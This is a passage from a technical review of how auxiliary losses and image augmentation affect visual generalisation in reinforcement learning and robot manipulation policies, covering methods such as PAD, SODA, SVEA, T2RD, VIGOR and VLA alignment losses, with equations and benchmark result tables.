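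Training the encoder jointly with the policy can make it less robust, because the critic's loss also shapes the encoder. If the background colour predicts reward in training, this loss encourages the encoder to record it, and the policy may fail when the colour changes. In Stooke and colleagues' examples, ATC encoders attended only to key objects, while encoders trained on reward also attended to potential distractions such as the score. This is a reason to test separately trained encoders under visual shift, although ATC's contrastive loss can also encourage the encoder to record a background that differs between episodes.

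Another kind of separation is to give the actor and critic their own encoders. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports better generalisation and faster learning with this setup than with a shared encoder. The actor's encoder doesn't have to carry information that only the critic needs, which may include details specific to the training levels.

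## Training on one appearance and testing on others

An agent trained in one unchanging scene can learn which parts of the image may later look different only through augmentation during training or further learning after deployment. Augmentation that changes colours, textures or backgrounds accounts for much of the robustness that researchers have measured in this setting, and by 2021 a method with no auxiliary loss had outperformed earlier methods that used one. Two methods from 2026 add auxiliary losses to this kind of augmentation and perform better still, most clearly in the hardest tests. All of these results depend on how closely the augmentation resembles the test images.

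### The DMControl Generalization Benchmark

The benchmark that made this setting standard comes from Hansen and Wang (2020), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*. It uses five tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite: walking, standing, swinging up a cartpole, catching a ball in a cup and spinning a finger. The agent trains in the ordinary scene, typically for 500,000 steps, and then faces a visual shift in one of four sets of test scenes:

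- Easy and hard colours change the colours of the background, the floor and the robot.
- Easy videos replace only the sky with natural footage.
- Hard videos replace the whole background, including the floor.

The hard videos may also remove useful information, because the floor's apparent motion can show how fast a walker is going. The benchmark leaves out lighting changes and image filters, which hurt performance the most in KAGE-Bench.

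### PAD: learning after deployment

A deployed robot usually receives no rewards, but it still has its camera images and a record of its own actions. Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment*, used these to keep training the encoder in the new scene. Their method, PAD, trains SAC jointly with an inverse-dynamics loss:

L_inv = ‖a_t − h(z_t, z_{t+1})‖²

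The small network h infers the action a_t from the latent states before and after it. The researchers preferred this to predicting the next latent state, which risks collapse. After deployment, the agent takes one gradient step on the inference loss L_inv for each new image, updating the encoder and h but not the actor, and then chooses its next action.

The experiments separate the effect of the loss during training from the effect of adapting afterwards. The table gives average returns under unseen visuals, with ten runs per task.

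| Agent | Random colours, 9 tasks | Video backgrounds, 8 tasks | Added objects, 5 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 467 | 497 | 583 |
| SAC trained with 100 colour schemes | 464 | 470 | 561 |
| SAC with the inverse-dynamics loss in training only | 489 | 533 | 677 |
| PAD | 532 | 569 | 698 |

With added objects, most of the gain came from the loss during training. This fits Hansen and colleagues' expectation that such an encoder would respond less to objects unrelated to the agent's actions. With random colours, adaptation contributed about twice as much as the training loss. The benefit of adaptation built up over the episode; when the agent discarded each update after one step, its average return on random colours was only 497.

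The results depended on the choice of auxiliary loss. With CURL's contrastive loss in place of inverse dynamics, the average on random colours was 444 without adaptation and 458 with it, both below plain SAC. In a maze task based on Doom, adapting with the inverse-dynamics loss lowered the return in all four test scenes, from 166 to −508 in the one with new ceiling textures. Adapting by predicting how an image has been rotated raised the return in all four. The researchers suggest that the auxiliary gradients have to correlate well enough with those of the main task. An agent without rewards can't detect when adaptation is making it worse, so someone has to choose a suitable loss beforehand.

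PAD also worked on a real robot arm with a policy trained in simulation. When the arm pushed a cube across a patterned tablecloth, adaptation raised the success rate from 64% to 88% over 25 trials. The cloth also increased friction, so this test combined a visual shift with a change in dynamics.

### SODA: making the features agree

SODA, the method that Hansen and Wang published with the benchmark, prepares for visual change during training and leaves the encoder alone afterwards. It uses a consistency loss, which trains the encoder to give similar features for a plain image and a heavily altered copy:

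L_SODA = ‖ŷ/‖ŷ‖ − ȳ/‖ȳ‖‖²

A momentum encoder and a projection layer turn the plain image into the target ȳ. The main encoder receives the altered copy, and two more small networks use its output to predict the target as ŷ. Dividing each vector by its length makes the loss equal to 2 − 2 cos(ŷ, ȳ), which depends only on the vectors' directions. The actor and critic train only on plain images (which still have random crops in these experiments), because heavy augmentation tends to destabilise value learning.

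To predict the target, the encoder has to extract what the two images share and ignore the alteration. It does not need to encode the training background, even if the target features contain it, because the prediction network can store a fixed background in its weights, as a decoder can. The slowly changing target and the reward-based losses help prevent collapse.

Hansen and Wang tried two kinds of augmentation. Random convolution passes the image through a layer with random weights, which changes colours and textures but largely keeps shapes. Random overlay blends the image in equal parts with a photograph from Places, a large collection of scenes.

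On easy videos, SODA with overlays averaged 810, compared with 521 for RAD, which uses only random crops. SAC trained directly on overlaid images, with no auxiliary loss, averaged 743. Overlays alone therefore produced 222 of the 289 points gained over RAD, and the rest of SODA added 67.

With random convolution, however, training SAC directly on the altered images lowered its average to 277, while SODA reached 583. SODA could therefore use an augmentation that otherwise disrupted learning. On the two walker tasks, Hansen and Wang also tested an agent that used random convolution in both the auxiliary loss and reinforcement learning. It did better than an agent without the auxiliary loss but worse than ordinary SODA, so both the consistency loss and training the policy on plain images helped.

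### SVEA: changing only the value loss

A year later, the same group found a way to train the critic on heavily altered images without an auxiliary loss. In *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, Hansen, Su and Wang traced much of the instability to the critic's training target. Suppose a step earns a reward of 1, the discount is 0.99, and the slow copy of the critic values the plain next image at 80. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 80 = 80.2. If the slow copy values one altered version of that image at 60 and another at 95, the target for the same step jumps between 60.4 and 95.05.

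Their method, SVEA, always computes the target y from the plain next image. It uses altered images only for the critic's current estimate:

L_SVEA = α(Q(z, a) − y)² + β(Q(z̃, a) − y)²

Here z is the latent state of the plain image, and z̃ is that of its altered copy. The two terms have equal weight by default, so the critic always trains on some plain images. The actor trains only on plain images, and its gradient does not reach the encoder.

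The loss pushes both estimates towards the same target, so it acts as a consistency loss on values. The features of the two images can differ as long as the critic assigns them the same value. But the actor never trains on an altered image, so it can be robust only if the features also become similar enough.

The table gives the average return over the benchmark's five tasks. All agents also used random crops or shifts. Hansen and colleagues took the scores for CURL, RAD, PAD and SODA from the SODA paper.

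| Agent | Auxiliary loss | Added augmentation | Hard colours | Easy videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURL | Contrastive | None | 497 | 526 |
| RAD | None | None | 568 | 521 |
| DrQ | None | None | 603 | 578 |
| PAD | Inverse dynamics, also after deployment | None | 652 | 660 |
| SODA | Consistency | Convolution | 850 | 583 |
| SODA | Consistency | Overlay | 826 | 810 |
| SVEA | None | Convolution | 895 | 687 |
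| SVEA | None | Overlay | 889 | 848 |

SVEA had a higher average score than SODA in both tests with either augmentation. CURL did worse than RAD on new colours and about the same on videos, which is expected because CURL's loss only matches two crops with the same colours.

SVEA also learned faster than DrQ in 27 of 30 combinations of task and augmentation. DrQ could match SVEA's sample efficiency by averaging over more altered copies, but this took about six times as much computing time. SVEA drops the auxiliary loss partly because a poorly chosen one can cause gradient interference. The experiments do not show whether a good auxiliary loss would improve SVEA further.

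### Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling

*Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents T2RD, a method with three auxiliary losses. T2RD compresses the encoder's output e_t to 200 numbers and splits them in half. The actor and critic receive only μ_t, the half meant to hold what the task needs. The other half, ε_t, is meant to hold the rest. A tilde marks features from an altered image. Features of plain images come from a momentum copy of the network.

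- The consistency loss, ‖μ̃_t − μ_t‖², makes the task half agree across the plain and altered versions of an image.
- The cross-reconstruction loss, ‖e_t − d(μ̃_t, ε_t)‖², trains a decoder d to rebuild the plain image's encoder output from the task half of the altered image and the other half of the plain one. If μ̃_t still contains traces of the alteration, they conflict with ε_t and raise the error.
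- The cross-dynamics loss, ‖P(μ̃_t, a_t) − μ_{t+1}‖², trains a network P to predict the next plain image's task half from the current altered image and the action.

The three losses have weights of 1, 100 and 0.1. SAC, which trains on plain images, also updates the encoder, and its updates are the only ones that use the reward.

Wang and colleagues added the dynamics loss to remove details such as the robot's shadow, which is part of the scene but doesn't help control. The loss probably doesn't do this, because a shadow follows from the robot's pose, so features that include it can still predict the next features well. Which details are removed probably depends mostly on what the augmentation alters. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that the method may discard appearance the task depends on, such as the texture of terrain a robot has to navigate.

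The table compares average returns over the five benchmark tasks. SGQN uses saliency maps and a consistency objective to exclude irrelevant pixels, and PIE-G uses an encoder pretrained on ImageNet photographs.

| Method | Hard colours | Easy videos | Hard videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEA | 889 | 848 | 470 |
| PIE-G | 896 | 835 | 680 |
| SGQN | 845 | 897 | 748 |
| T2RD | 924 | 900 | 703 |

T2RD had the highest score in 9 of the 15 combinations of task and test, but SGQN had a higher average on hard videos. The comparison also favours T2RD in one respect, because T2RD uses random convolution or random overlay with equal probability, while SVEA's scores here come from overlays alone.

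To isolate the effect of the losses, Wang and colleagues removed all three and kept the mixed augmentation. On cartpole swing-up and finger spinning with hard videos, this version learned more slowly than T2RD and ended with lower returns. They report this only as learning curves. The closest comparison with exact scores is SVEA retrained with the same mixed augmentation, whose scores are averaged here over the same two tasks.

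| Agent | Hard colours | Easy videos | Hard videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEA, overlays only | 902 | 795 | 364 |
| SVEA, mixed augmentation | 910 | 866 | 621 |
| T2RD, mixed augmentation | 921 | 907 | 779 |

On hard videos, the mixture alone raised SVEA's return by 257, and T2RD's return was another 158 higher. T2RD's lead cannot all be credited to the auxiliary losses, because the agents also train the critic differently. With hard colours, there was almost no room left for improvement.

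Two variants of T2RD suggest that the targets of its losses matter. The average score on hard videos fell from 779 to 564 when the dynamics loss predicted the features of the next altered image instead of the next plain one, and from 779 to 570 when the model reconstructed pixels instead of features.

The contribution of each loss is less certain. Wang and colleagues call dynamics prediction critical on the control tasks, but on two simulated robot-arm tasks, removing it hurt performance least. On the task of inserting a peg into a box, the average return over four test scenes was 156 with all the losses, 146 without dynamics prediction, 135 without reconstruction and 120 without consistency. The runs varied too widely to establish this ranking.

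### VIGOR: consistency for an agent that plans

Some agents choose actions by planning. TD-MPC2, for example, predicts the latent states that many candidate action sequences would produce and looks for a sequence with a high predicted return. If an unfamiliar background distorts the first latent state, the error carries into every later prediction. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) proposes two consistency losses to address this problem.

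Each training round works as follows:

1. The agent randomly divides a batch of stored sequences in half. It shifts the first image of every sequence by a few pixels, and in one half also blends that image with a photograph.
2. The encoder turns all these images into latent states.
3. The dynamics model d predicts the next latent states from them and the recorded actions, one step at a time.
4. The dynamics consistency loss compares every prediction with the latent state of the actual later image, which has only a small shift.
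5. The encoder consistency loss compares the latent states of lightly and heavily altered copies of the same image.

In symbols, leaving out the smaller weights on later steps, the two losses are

L_dyn = Σ_h ‖ẑ_{t+h} − z̄_{t+h}‖², with ẑ_{t+h} = d(ẑ_{t+h−1}, a_{t+h−1})

L_enc = ‖z̃/‖z̃‖ − z̄/‖z̄‖‖²

Here ẑ is a prediction, z̃ is the latent state of a heavily altered image, and z̄ is the latent state of a lightly altered one. No gradient passes through z̄. L_dyn replaces TD-MPC2's next-state loss, and L_enc adapts SODA's loss. The agent keeps TD-MPC2's reward and value losses. Unlike VIBES, which trains among distractors, VIGOR trains only in the clean scene.

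Park and colleagues tested it on six control tasks and four robot-arm tasks from Robosuite, with ten runs per task. The tests changed the robot's colour, the background's colour, the camera's position, and the light's position, colour or movement, or put video in the background. The table gives the average return under unseen visuals.

| Agent | Control tasks | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 599 | 40 |
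| DreamerV3 | 635 | 64 |
| SVEA | 726 | 83 |
| SRM (augmentation that masks image frequencies) | 752 | 92 |
| DreamerV3 with VIGOR's losses and augmentation | 768 | 98 |
| VIGOR | 778 | 132 |

VIGOR outperformed SRM by only 3.4% on the control tasks but by 43.6% on Robosuite, though the Robosuite tasks remained far from solved. VIGOR averaged 333 for inserting a peg and 144 for opening a door, but 35 for lifting a cube and 16 for fitting a nut. Handling camera rotations, which change the geometry of the image, also remained difficult.

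The ablation used two tasks from each set and kept the rest of the agent the same.

| Version | Control tasks | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|
| Overlays, neither consistency loss | 627 | 79 |
| Overlays, encoder loss only | 734 | 111 |
| Overlays, dynamics loss only | 770 | 211 |
| Overlays and both losses | 823 | 238 |
| Both losses, small shifts only | 690 | 113 |

Removing both losses lowered the return by 24% on the control tasks and by 67% on Robosuite. Removing the overlays but keeping the losses also hurt performance substantially. The overlays and losses therefore depend on each other. The overlays add visual variety, and the losses train the encoder and dynamics model to ignore it. This is stronger evidence that auxiliary losses help under unseen visuals than the comparisons of SODA and T2RD with other agents, because it compares versions of the same design with and without the losses.

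The result still leaves some doubt about how much of the benefit is robustness. A planning agent needs accurate predictions of its latent states even in the training scene, so part of the drop may reflect poorer learning of the task. The drop may also be smaller for agents that do not plan. Putting overlays on every image, instead of leaving half of them only lightly altered, reduced the return on the control tasks to 516, although plain SAC had learned fairly well from such images in SODA's experiments.

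### How closely the tests resemble the augmentation

Agents in this setting never train on the test scenes, but their designers choose the augmentation knowing what kind of change to expect. Random convolution recolours the image, much as the colour tests do. Random overlay adds natural photographs, and the video tests add natural footage. However, the overlay covers the whole image at half strength, including the robot, while the video tests replace the background and leave the robot fully visible.

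T2RD's experiments show how much this choice matters. The table gives average results over three tasks (finger spinning, cartpole swing-up and standing), and every row uses the same three losses.

| Augmentation used by T2RD | Hard colours | Easy videos | Hard videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random convolution | 925 | 634 | 284 |
| Random overlay | 845 | 860 | 609 |
| Either, with equal probability | 935 | 928 | 818 |

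The losses did not make up for unsuitable augmentation. On hard videos, changing the augmentation from convolution to the mixture added 534 points, far more than T2RD's lead over SVEA when both used the mixture.

Some robustness carries over to changes that don't resemble the augmentation. SODA with overlays averaged 826 on hard colours, against 568 for RAD, even though Hansen and Wang point out that an overlaid photograph looks little like a recoloured scene. SODA with random convolution transferred less well to videos, scoring only 62 points more than RAD on the easy ones. Overlays probably transfer better because they alter local colours and textures as well as adding shapes.

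Park and colleagues argue that VIGOR's robustness comes from consistency between latent states, not from the choice of augmentation. On three tasks, VIGOR still did well when random convolution or frequency masking replaced overlays. But Park and colleagues also found that overlays did better than convolution, so the choice had some effect. SimGRL, which trains on shifted overlays, scored highest with hard video backgrounds, ahead of VIGOR.

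Training on images that closely resemble the test images is not enough to make a policy robust. In the PAD experiments, one agent trained on 100 colour schemes drawn from a narrower range of the test distribution, because training on the full range did not converge. It did no better than plain SAC on random colours. Value learning also has to stay stable, which SODA and SVEA achieve by computing the critic's targets from plain images.

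### When the policy misuses good features

Latent Space Perturbation (LSP), which Zelezetsky and colleagues published in November 2026, needs neither an auxiliary loss nor altered images. It builds on their finding, already described for changed backgrounds, that the latent state moves mostly along the leading training directions. This was also true for moving objects that resembled the agent, where the ten leading directions accounted for 96.1% of the squared movement of the average latent state, and for changes to the agent's own appearance, where they accounted for 85.2%.

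These percentages may overstate the effect of appearance. The training images covered many positions of the agent, whereas the test images held the task state fixed and varied only the appearance. Part of the shift in the average latent state could therefore come from comparing one task state with the average of many, and that part would naturally follow the leading training directions.

Another measurement avoids this problem. The researchers held the task state fixed, changed the visuals, and found the main directions in which the features varied. These lay almost entirely within the space spanned by the leading training directions. The same pattern appeared in Procgen games. It also appeared in a frozen DINOv2 encoder, a large network pretrained on images, when the visual changes were moderate.

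LSP adds noise along those directions while the agent trains:

ẑ = z + Σ_i p_i √λ_i ε_i v_i

The vectors v_i are the leading directions, λ_i is the variance of the features along each one, ε_i is random noise, and p_i sets the strength of that noise. If the features vary along a direction with a standard deviation of 2 and p_i is 0.9, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.8. The agent recomputes the directions during training. In the platform game, a strength of about 0.9 worked best, and noise of equal size in every direction made the agent perform worse than it did with no noise.

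PPO with LSP finished training with a higher score than plain PPO on each of five Procgen games. Zelezetsky and colleagues report that it also beat RAD on four of the five. These comparisons rest on learning curves without significance tests, and the researchers used the best noise schedule and strength for each game. In Heist, CTRL, which has a self-supervised auxiliary loss, was clearly the best method. On a simulated door-opening task, LSP raised SAC's average reward from about 13 to 20.

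A policy can fail even when the encoder has kept the information it needs. Suppose one feature encodes the distance to a gap and ranges from −2 to 2 in training, but a purple background adds 5 to it. Subtracting 5 would recover the distance, but the actor has never received a value above 2 and may respond badly. Adding noise to this feature during training prepares the actor for some values outside the usual range. PAD updates the encoder while keeping the actor fixed, which may help by moving the features back towards values the actor can use.

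Other failures begin in the encoder. If the purple background adds only 1 to the feature, a gap at distance 0 on purple gives the same value as one at distance 1 on a black background. Unless another feature reveals the background, no actor can distinguish the two. Movement along familiar directions can occur in both kinds of failure, so the measurements alone can't show which is more common.

LSP's gains don't resolve this question either, because the encoder keeps learning during training and the noise may improve its features as well. A clearer test would freeze an encoder trained without noise, retrain only the actor with LSP, and measure the return under unseen visuals. A higher return would mean that the original actor had used adequate features badly. Any gain would still have limits. When Zelezetsky and colleagues inverted all the colours, or changed the background, distractors and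 agent together, the features moved partly outside the leading training directions and LSP's advantage over plain SAC shrank.

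## Auxiliary losses in robot manipulation policies

Some robot arms learn from reward, such as the suction arm of Li and colleagues or the simulated arm that VIBES controlled in front of photographed rooms. Many others learn by behaviour cloning, in which a person demonstrates the task and the policy learns to copy the recorded actions. The loss for each recorded step is

L_BC = −log π(a | o, g)

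where a is the demonstrated action, o the image and g the goal or instruction. Every image comes with a correct action, so the encoder no longer depends on rare and noisy rewards. But the demonstrations usually cover only a few scenes.

Many policies also start from a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network trained on images and text from the internet and then on robot demonstrations. Its encoder already has general features, but further training (fine-tuning) on a small set of demonstrations can narrow them. In *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a policy to pick up a green mug with a real robot arm. When they told it to pick up a pink mug of the same shape, it still reached for the green one 90% of the time.

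In robot manipulation, auxiliary losses have helped most when they let the encoder learn from images without recorded actions, or when the starting model's features were weak. With a stronger starting model, copying the features of an outside vision model made the policy less robust. Demonstrations that already contain the visual changes generally work better than an auxiliary loss, but they cost more to collect.

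### Imitation before large pretrained models

In *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation*, Chen, Toyer and colleagues (2021) added five losses to behaviour cloning on ten simulated tasks, with at least five runs per task. The losses were for reconstructing the image, predicting the next image, inferring the action from two successive images, matching two altered copies of an image, and matching successive images. The table shows the average return on five of the tasks when the encoder was trained jointly on cloning and one of these losses.

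| Task | Cloning, no augmentation | Cloning with augmentation | Augmentation and one auxiliary loss (range over the five) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 452 | 874 | 889 to 912 |
| Cheetah running | 617 | 690 | 716 to 724 |
| Finger spinning | 940 | 730 | 725 to 755 |
| FruitBot, new levels | 2.2 | 13.7 | 3.3 to 10.9 |
| Miner, new levels | 0.8 | 2.7 | 1.0 to 2.0 |

The losses gave small gains on the first three tasks, which come from the DeepMind Control Suite with unchanged visuals. All five losses hurt performance on the new levels of FruitBot and Miner, two Procgen games. Augmentation usually had a much larger effect than any of the losses. It lowered the return on finger spinning, probably because it included rotations, and the correct action depends on the finger's angle.

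Chen and colleagues suggest that the losses favour whatever differs most visibly between images, while the correct action often depends on a small detail. For example, if the agent's heading changes by a few degrees, the demonstrator may turn right instead of left. In the platform game CoinRun, an encoder trained to match altered copies of an image responded mainly to the background and much less to obstacles.

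### Invariance Co-training

Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2025), in *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization*, used auxiliary losses to learn from images that cloning cannot use. They photographed or rendered a motionless scene from many viewpoints, with different lighting and clutter. Such images have no recorded actions, but they are cheap to produce and show which differences in appearance leave the state unchanged. The policy trains on both these images and the demonstrations, minimising

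L = L_BC + λ_align L_align + λ_cam L_cam + λ_box L_box

The alignment loss compares pairs of images:

L_align = Σ_same ‖u_i − u_j‖² + Σ_different max(0, 0.5 − ‖u_i − u_j‖²)

Here u is the output of a small network applied to the encoder's features. The first sum pulls together the outputs for images of the same state. The second pushes apart the outputs for images of different states until their squared distance reaches 0.5, so a pair at 0.2 adds 0.3 to the loss and a pair at 0.6 adds nothing. Half of each batch comes from a single task, because otherwise the encoder could separate most pairs by recognising the task, much as features of a fixed background can identify the right match in a contrastive loss.

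The camera-pose loss uses two images of the same state from cameras with known positions. A second small network turns each image's features into an output v, and the difference between the two outputs has to match the movement from one camera to the other:

L_cam = ‖v_k − v_l − T(E_k⁻¹E_l)‖²

E_k and E_l are the camera poses, and T rescales distances so that they are comparable between scenes. This loss encourages the encoder to record the viewpoint, which the alignment loss treats as irrelevant. Both losses can be low at once because separate networks take the features as input. The policy probably benefits from viewpoint information, since it has to convert positions in the image into movements of the arm. The optional bounding-box loss trains the encoder to locate the important objects.

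The main tests used two real robots, a Franka arm that put a pen in a cup and a WidowX arm that opened a tap and worked with a kitchen rack. Each task had 200 demonstrations, and the researchers moved the cameras after every ten. They ran each method 20 times under changed viewpoints, lighting and clutter. Average success was about 40% higher than with plain cloning and 18% higher than with demonstrations augmented by image-generating models, where the percentages appear to be percentage points. The image generators could produce views rotated by about 30° but failed at larger angles. With 20 trials, a success rate near one half has a standard error of 11 points, so the larger gain is much better established than the smaller one.

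Yang and colleagues also tested whether more varied data alone would be enough. They added about 2,000 recordings from DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations, to the training data. Plain cloning with this data succeeded in only 20% to 30% of trials from new viewpoints. Using the same recordings with the auxiliary losses raised success to 60% on the pen task and 70% on a task of putting a book in a container. With added distractors, the losses raised success by 20 percentage points.

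Removing the camera-pose and box losses together lowered success by 25 percentage points under new viewpoints and by 32.5 points with distractors. Keeping both but removing the alignment loss gave only about 10% to 15% success. The alignment loss was therefore necessary, but it worked much better with the other two. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the camera-pose and box losses.

More varied motionless scenes also helped. With ten images per state, success from new viewpoints rose from 27% with 100 scenes to 43% with 10,000. In a separate simulation, a policy trained on demonstrations with the same kinds of visual change as the test did best overall, although Invariance Co-training nearly matched it under new colours and lighting. With five distractors, plain cloning succeeded about 10% of the time and Invariance Co-training more than 40%.

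### Over-invariance

A loss that trains a policy to ignore visual changes can also make it ignore changes that matter, a failure called over-invariance. Suppose a gripper opens to 8 cm and must grasp a block 5 cm wide, which leaves 1.5 cm of clearance on each side. A new tablecloth changes most of the image, but the reach should stay the same. If the block moves 3 cm to the left, far fewer pixels change, but a gripper that repeats the old reach will bring one finger down on the block. A policy that made the same reach for every image would be unaffected by the tablecloth but would fail whenever the block moved sideways by more than the clearance.

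*What to Ignore, What to React* pairs a loss for ignoring irrelevant changes with one for noticing relevant ones. Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Ignore, What to React*, apply both while fine-tuning a VLA by reinforcement learning with PPO. For each image o, they make two altered versions:

- The task-preserving version, o_keep, has no distractors and a different background. The robot, the target object and the plate on which it belongs stay the same.
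- The task-altering version, o_alt, shows the target object in a different position or orientation.

The two losses compare the probabilities that the policy gives to its actions:

L_inv = D(π(· | o), π(· | o_keep))

L_sens = −min(c, D(π(· | o), π(· | o_alt)))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. No gradient passes through the altered version. SODA and VIGOR, the consistency methods tested in simulated control, compare latent states, whereas these losses compare actions.

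In the block example, suppose the policy aims at a point with a random spread of 2 cm. If the new tablecloth moves its aim by 2 cm, the divergence is 2²/(2 × 2²) = 0.5, and L_inv pushes it back towards zero. If the block moves 3 cm and the aim follows it exactly, the divergence is 3²/(2 × 2²) = 1.125. With c = 0.8, L_sens is then −0.8, compared with 0 for a policy that ignores the move. The cap c keeps the policy from exaggerating its response without limit. But L_sens would also be −0.8 if the aim moved 3 cm in the wrong direction, because it depends only on how much the action changes. The policy can learn which action is right only from the task reward.

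The tests used one simulated pick-and-place task and no real robot. Each test setting had three runs of 128 episodes. Plain PPO was already trained on varied scenes, with 16 table textures, 16 kinds of object and random starting positions. The table gives success rates under unseen conditions for π0.5, one of the two VLAs tested.

| Training | New table textures | New lighting | New target positions | More clutter | Average |
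|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 63.5% | 28.5% | 56.5% | 36.5% | 46.3% |
| PPO and L_inv | 72.9% | 44.6% | 67.9% | 50.0% | 58.9% |
| PPO and L_sens | 64.0% | 33.5% | 53.3% | 41.1% | 48.0% |
| PPO and both | 80.2% | 51.7% | 69.4% | 50.2% | 62.9% |

With OpenVLA, the other VLA, both losses together raised the average from 77.9% to 87.0%. The improvement under new lighting is notable because neither altered version changed the lighting. Some of the benefit may come from the altered images themselves, which the comparison can't rule out because it includes no agent trained directly on them with PPO.

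The results give little sign that over-invariance was a problem here. L_inv alone raised success with new target positions by 11 points, and L_sens added only 1.5 more. L_sens helped more under new textures and lighting, where the policy should ignore the change. PPO probably limited over-invariance by itself, because a policy that ignored the block's position would miss it and lose reward. The risk should be greater for a loss that trains on images without actions or rewards.

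Making the altered versions requires knowing which pixels belong to the target and being able to move it. The simulator makes both possible. Peng and colleagues suggest that a segmentation model could find the objects in real images, but they have not tested this.

### Guiding attention with differences in return

*Gaze on the Prize* (Lee, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) does not require anyone to specify which image details matter. It assumes that if two images have similar features but lead to different returns, the details that distinguish them are probably important. For example, when a robot pokes a cube with a peg, two images may look nearly identical, but the peg is lined up in one and slightly off in the other, and only the first leads to success.

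The method places an attention module between the encoder and the rest of the agent. The module outputs five numbers that define an oval region of the image. Features inside the region keep most of their strength, and features further away fade. An auxiliary loss trains the module as follows:

1. The agent stores the features and returns of up to 100,000 observations.
2. It draws 1,024 of them as anchors and finds the 16 most similar observations to each.
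3. For each anchor, it picks one similar observation with a higher return and one with a lower return.
4. It applies the current attention to all three and updates the module to reduce the loss.

The loss is

L = max(0, D(z_a, z₊) − D(z_a, z₋) + 0.5)

where z_a, z₊ and z₋ are the attended features of the anchor, the higher-return observation and the lower-return one, and D is one minus the cosine between two vectors. If both distances are 0.3, the loss is 0.5. It falls to zero once the lower-return observation is at least 0.5 further away than the higher-return one, which the module can achieve only by attending to a region where they differ. The loss sends no gradient to the convolutional encoder, so it changes which features the policy uses without changing how the encoder computes them.

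Lee and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, on seven manipulation tasks with three training runs each. On the cube-poking task, PPO with the full method reached 50% success 2.52 times as fast as plain PPO, measured in environment steps. On a task of standing a peg upright, only the full method passed 50% success.

The experiments also included scenes with random objects, some similar in shape and colour to the ones that mattered. When the robot had to push a T-shaped block through this clutter, the agent with attention and the auxiliary loss learned the task, but without the loss it did worse than plain PPO. The clutter was present in both training and testing, so the results don't cover unseen clutter. No agent was trained on more varied scenes. A version of CURL did well on some tasks and less well on others.

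The method depends on differences in return, which the dense rewards in these tasks provide. If nearly every attempt earns zero, the method has few useful comparisons to make. The single region may also be too limited for a robot that has to watch two hands at once.

### How fine-tuning narrows the features

In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) compared OpenVLA with the vision-language model it was built from. They asked both models whether a scene contained a certain sign or symbol, and where. The original model answered correctly 62% of the time for weather symbols and 48% for traffic signs. After training on robot actions, accuracy fell to 32% and 29%. Accuracy for colours stayed at 69%, perhaps because robot tasks often require telling colours apart.

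Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *FiberTune* why the action loss permits this. For a small change Δr in the features, the predicted action changes by approximately JΔr, where J measures how strongly each feature affects the action. Suppose one feature records a block's position and another its colour, and the robot grasps red and blue blocks the same way. Then J is zero for the colour feature. Shrinking that feature leaves the predicted action and the loss unchanged, so fine-tuning can erase the colour.

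Freezing the encoder would keep the colour but also prevent it from learning what the task needs. Kachaev and colleagues found that a frozen encoder reduced success to 5% or less in all 13 test settings. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller drop of 40% with a different VLA.

### Aligning with a frozen model

An alignment loss is a compromise that lets the encoder change but penalises it for moving away from a frozen reference model, the teacher. Kachaev and colleagues use

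L_align = −(1/k) Σ_j cos(P(h_j), t_j)

where h_j is the VLA's feature vector for image patch j, t_j the teacher's vector for the same patch, and P a network that converts one kind of vector into the other. P keeps its random starting weights. When it was trainable, the results were worse, probably because P could lower the loss by adapting while the VLA's features stayed as they were.

In simulation, alignment raised average success under visual changes from 66% to 72%, with 128 random starting conditions per setting. This improvement occurred even though the training data already had some visual variety, with 16 different tables and 16 objects.

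FiberTune aligns only the part of the features that the action loss does not constrain. It fits a linear map from the features to the demonstrated actions, removes the directions this map uses, and compares what remains with the teacher. Another term spreads the remaining information over many directions. On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark that tests the policy in a new environment, π0.5 completed five instructions in a row in 72.1% of 1,000 trials with the added losses and 61.4% without them. On a real SO-101 arm, success rose from 93 to 100 of 128 trials. With a green block absent from the training data, it rose from 15 to 20 of 32. Lin and colleagues call the green-block result suggestive, and the overall difference on the real arm is also small enough to be due to chance.

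Anchor-Align, a method from Dalal and colleagues, uses the original vision-language model as the teacher, so the policy keeps its own earlier features instead of adopting another network's. One loss penalises changes to these features at every layer. A second trains the model to name the direction of each demonstrated movement, such as "left" or "up", so that its language stays connected to its actions. The table gives success rates in two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus.

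| Training | LIBERO-PRO, average | Objects in swapped positions | LIBERO-Plus, average | New background textures | New lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 61.0% | 2.3% | 85.1% | 90.7% | 93.2% |
| Cloning with the pretrained network frozen | 43.1% | 0.0% | 59.9% | 70.9% | 84.9% |
| Cloning with added image and text data | 48.5% | 0.0% | 72.4% | 93.8% | 96.9% |
| Anchor-Align | 71.9% | 22.6% | 90.3% | 99.6% | 99.0% |

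Adding general image and text data helped with new backgrounds and lighting but lowered both averages. Anchor-Align did better on every measure in the table, though it still failed most of the time when objects had swapped places. It also improved on cloning in eight task settings on real robots with one or two arms.

### When the teacher is worse than the student

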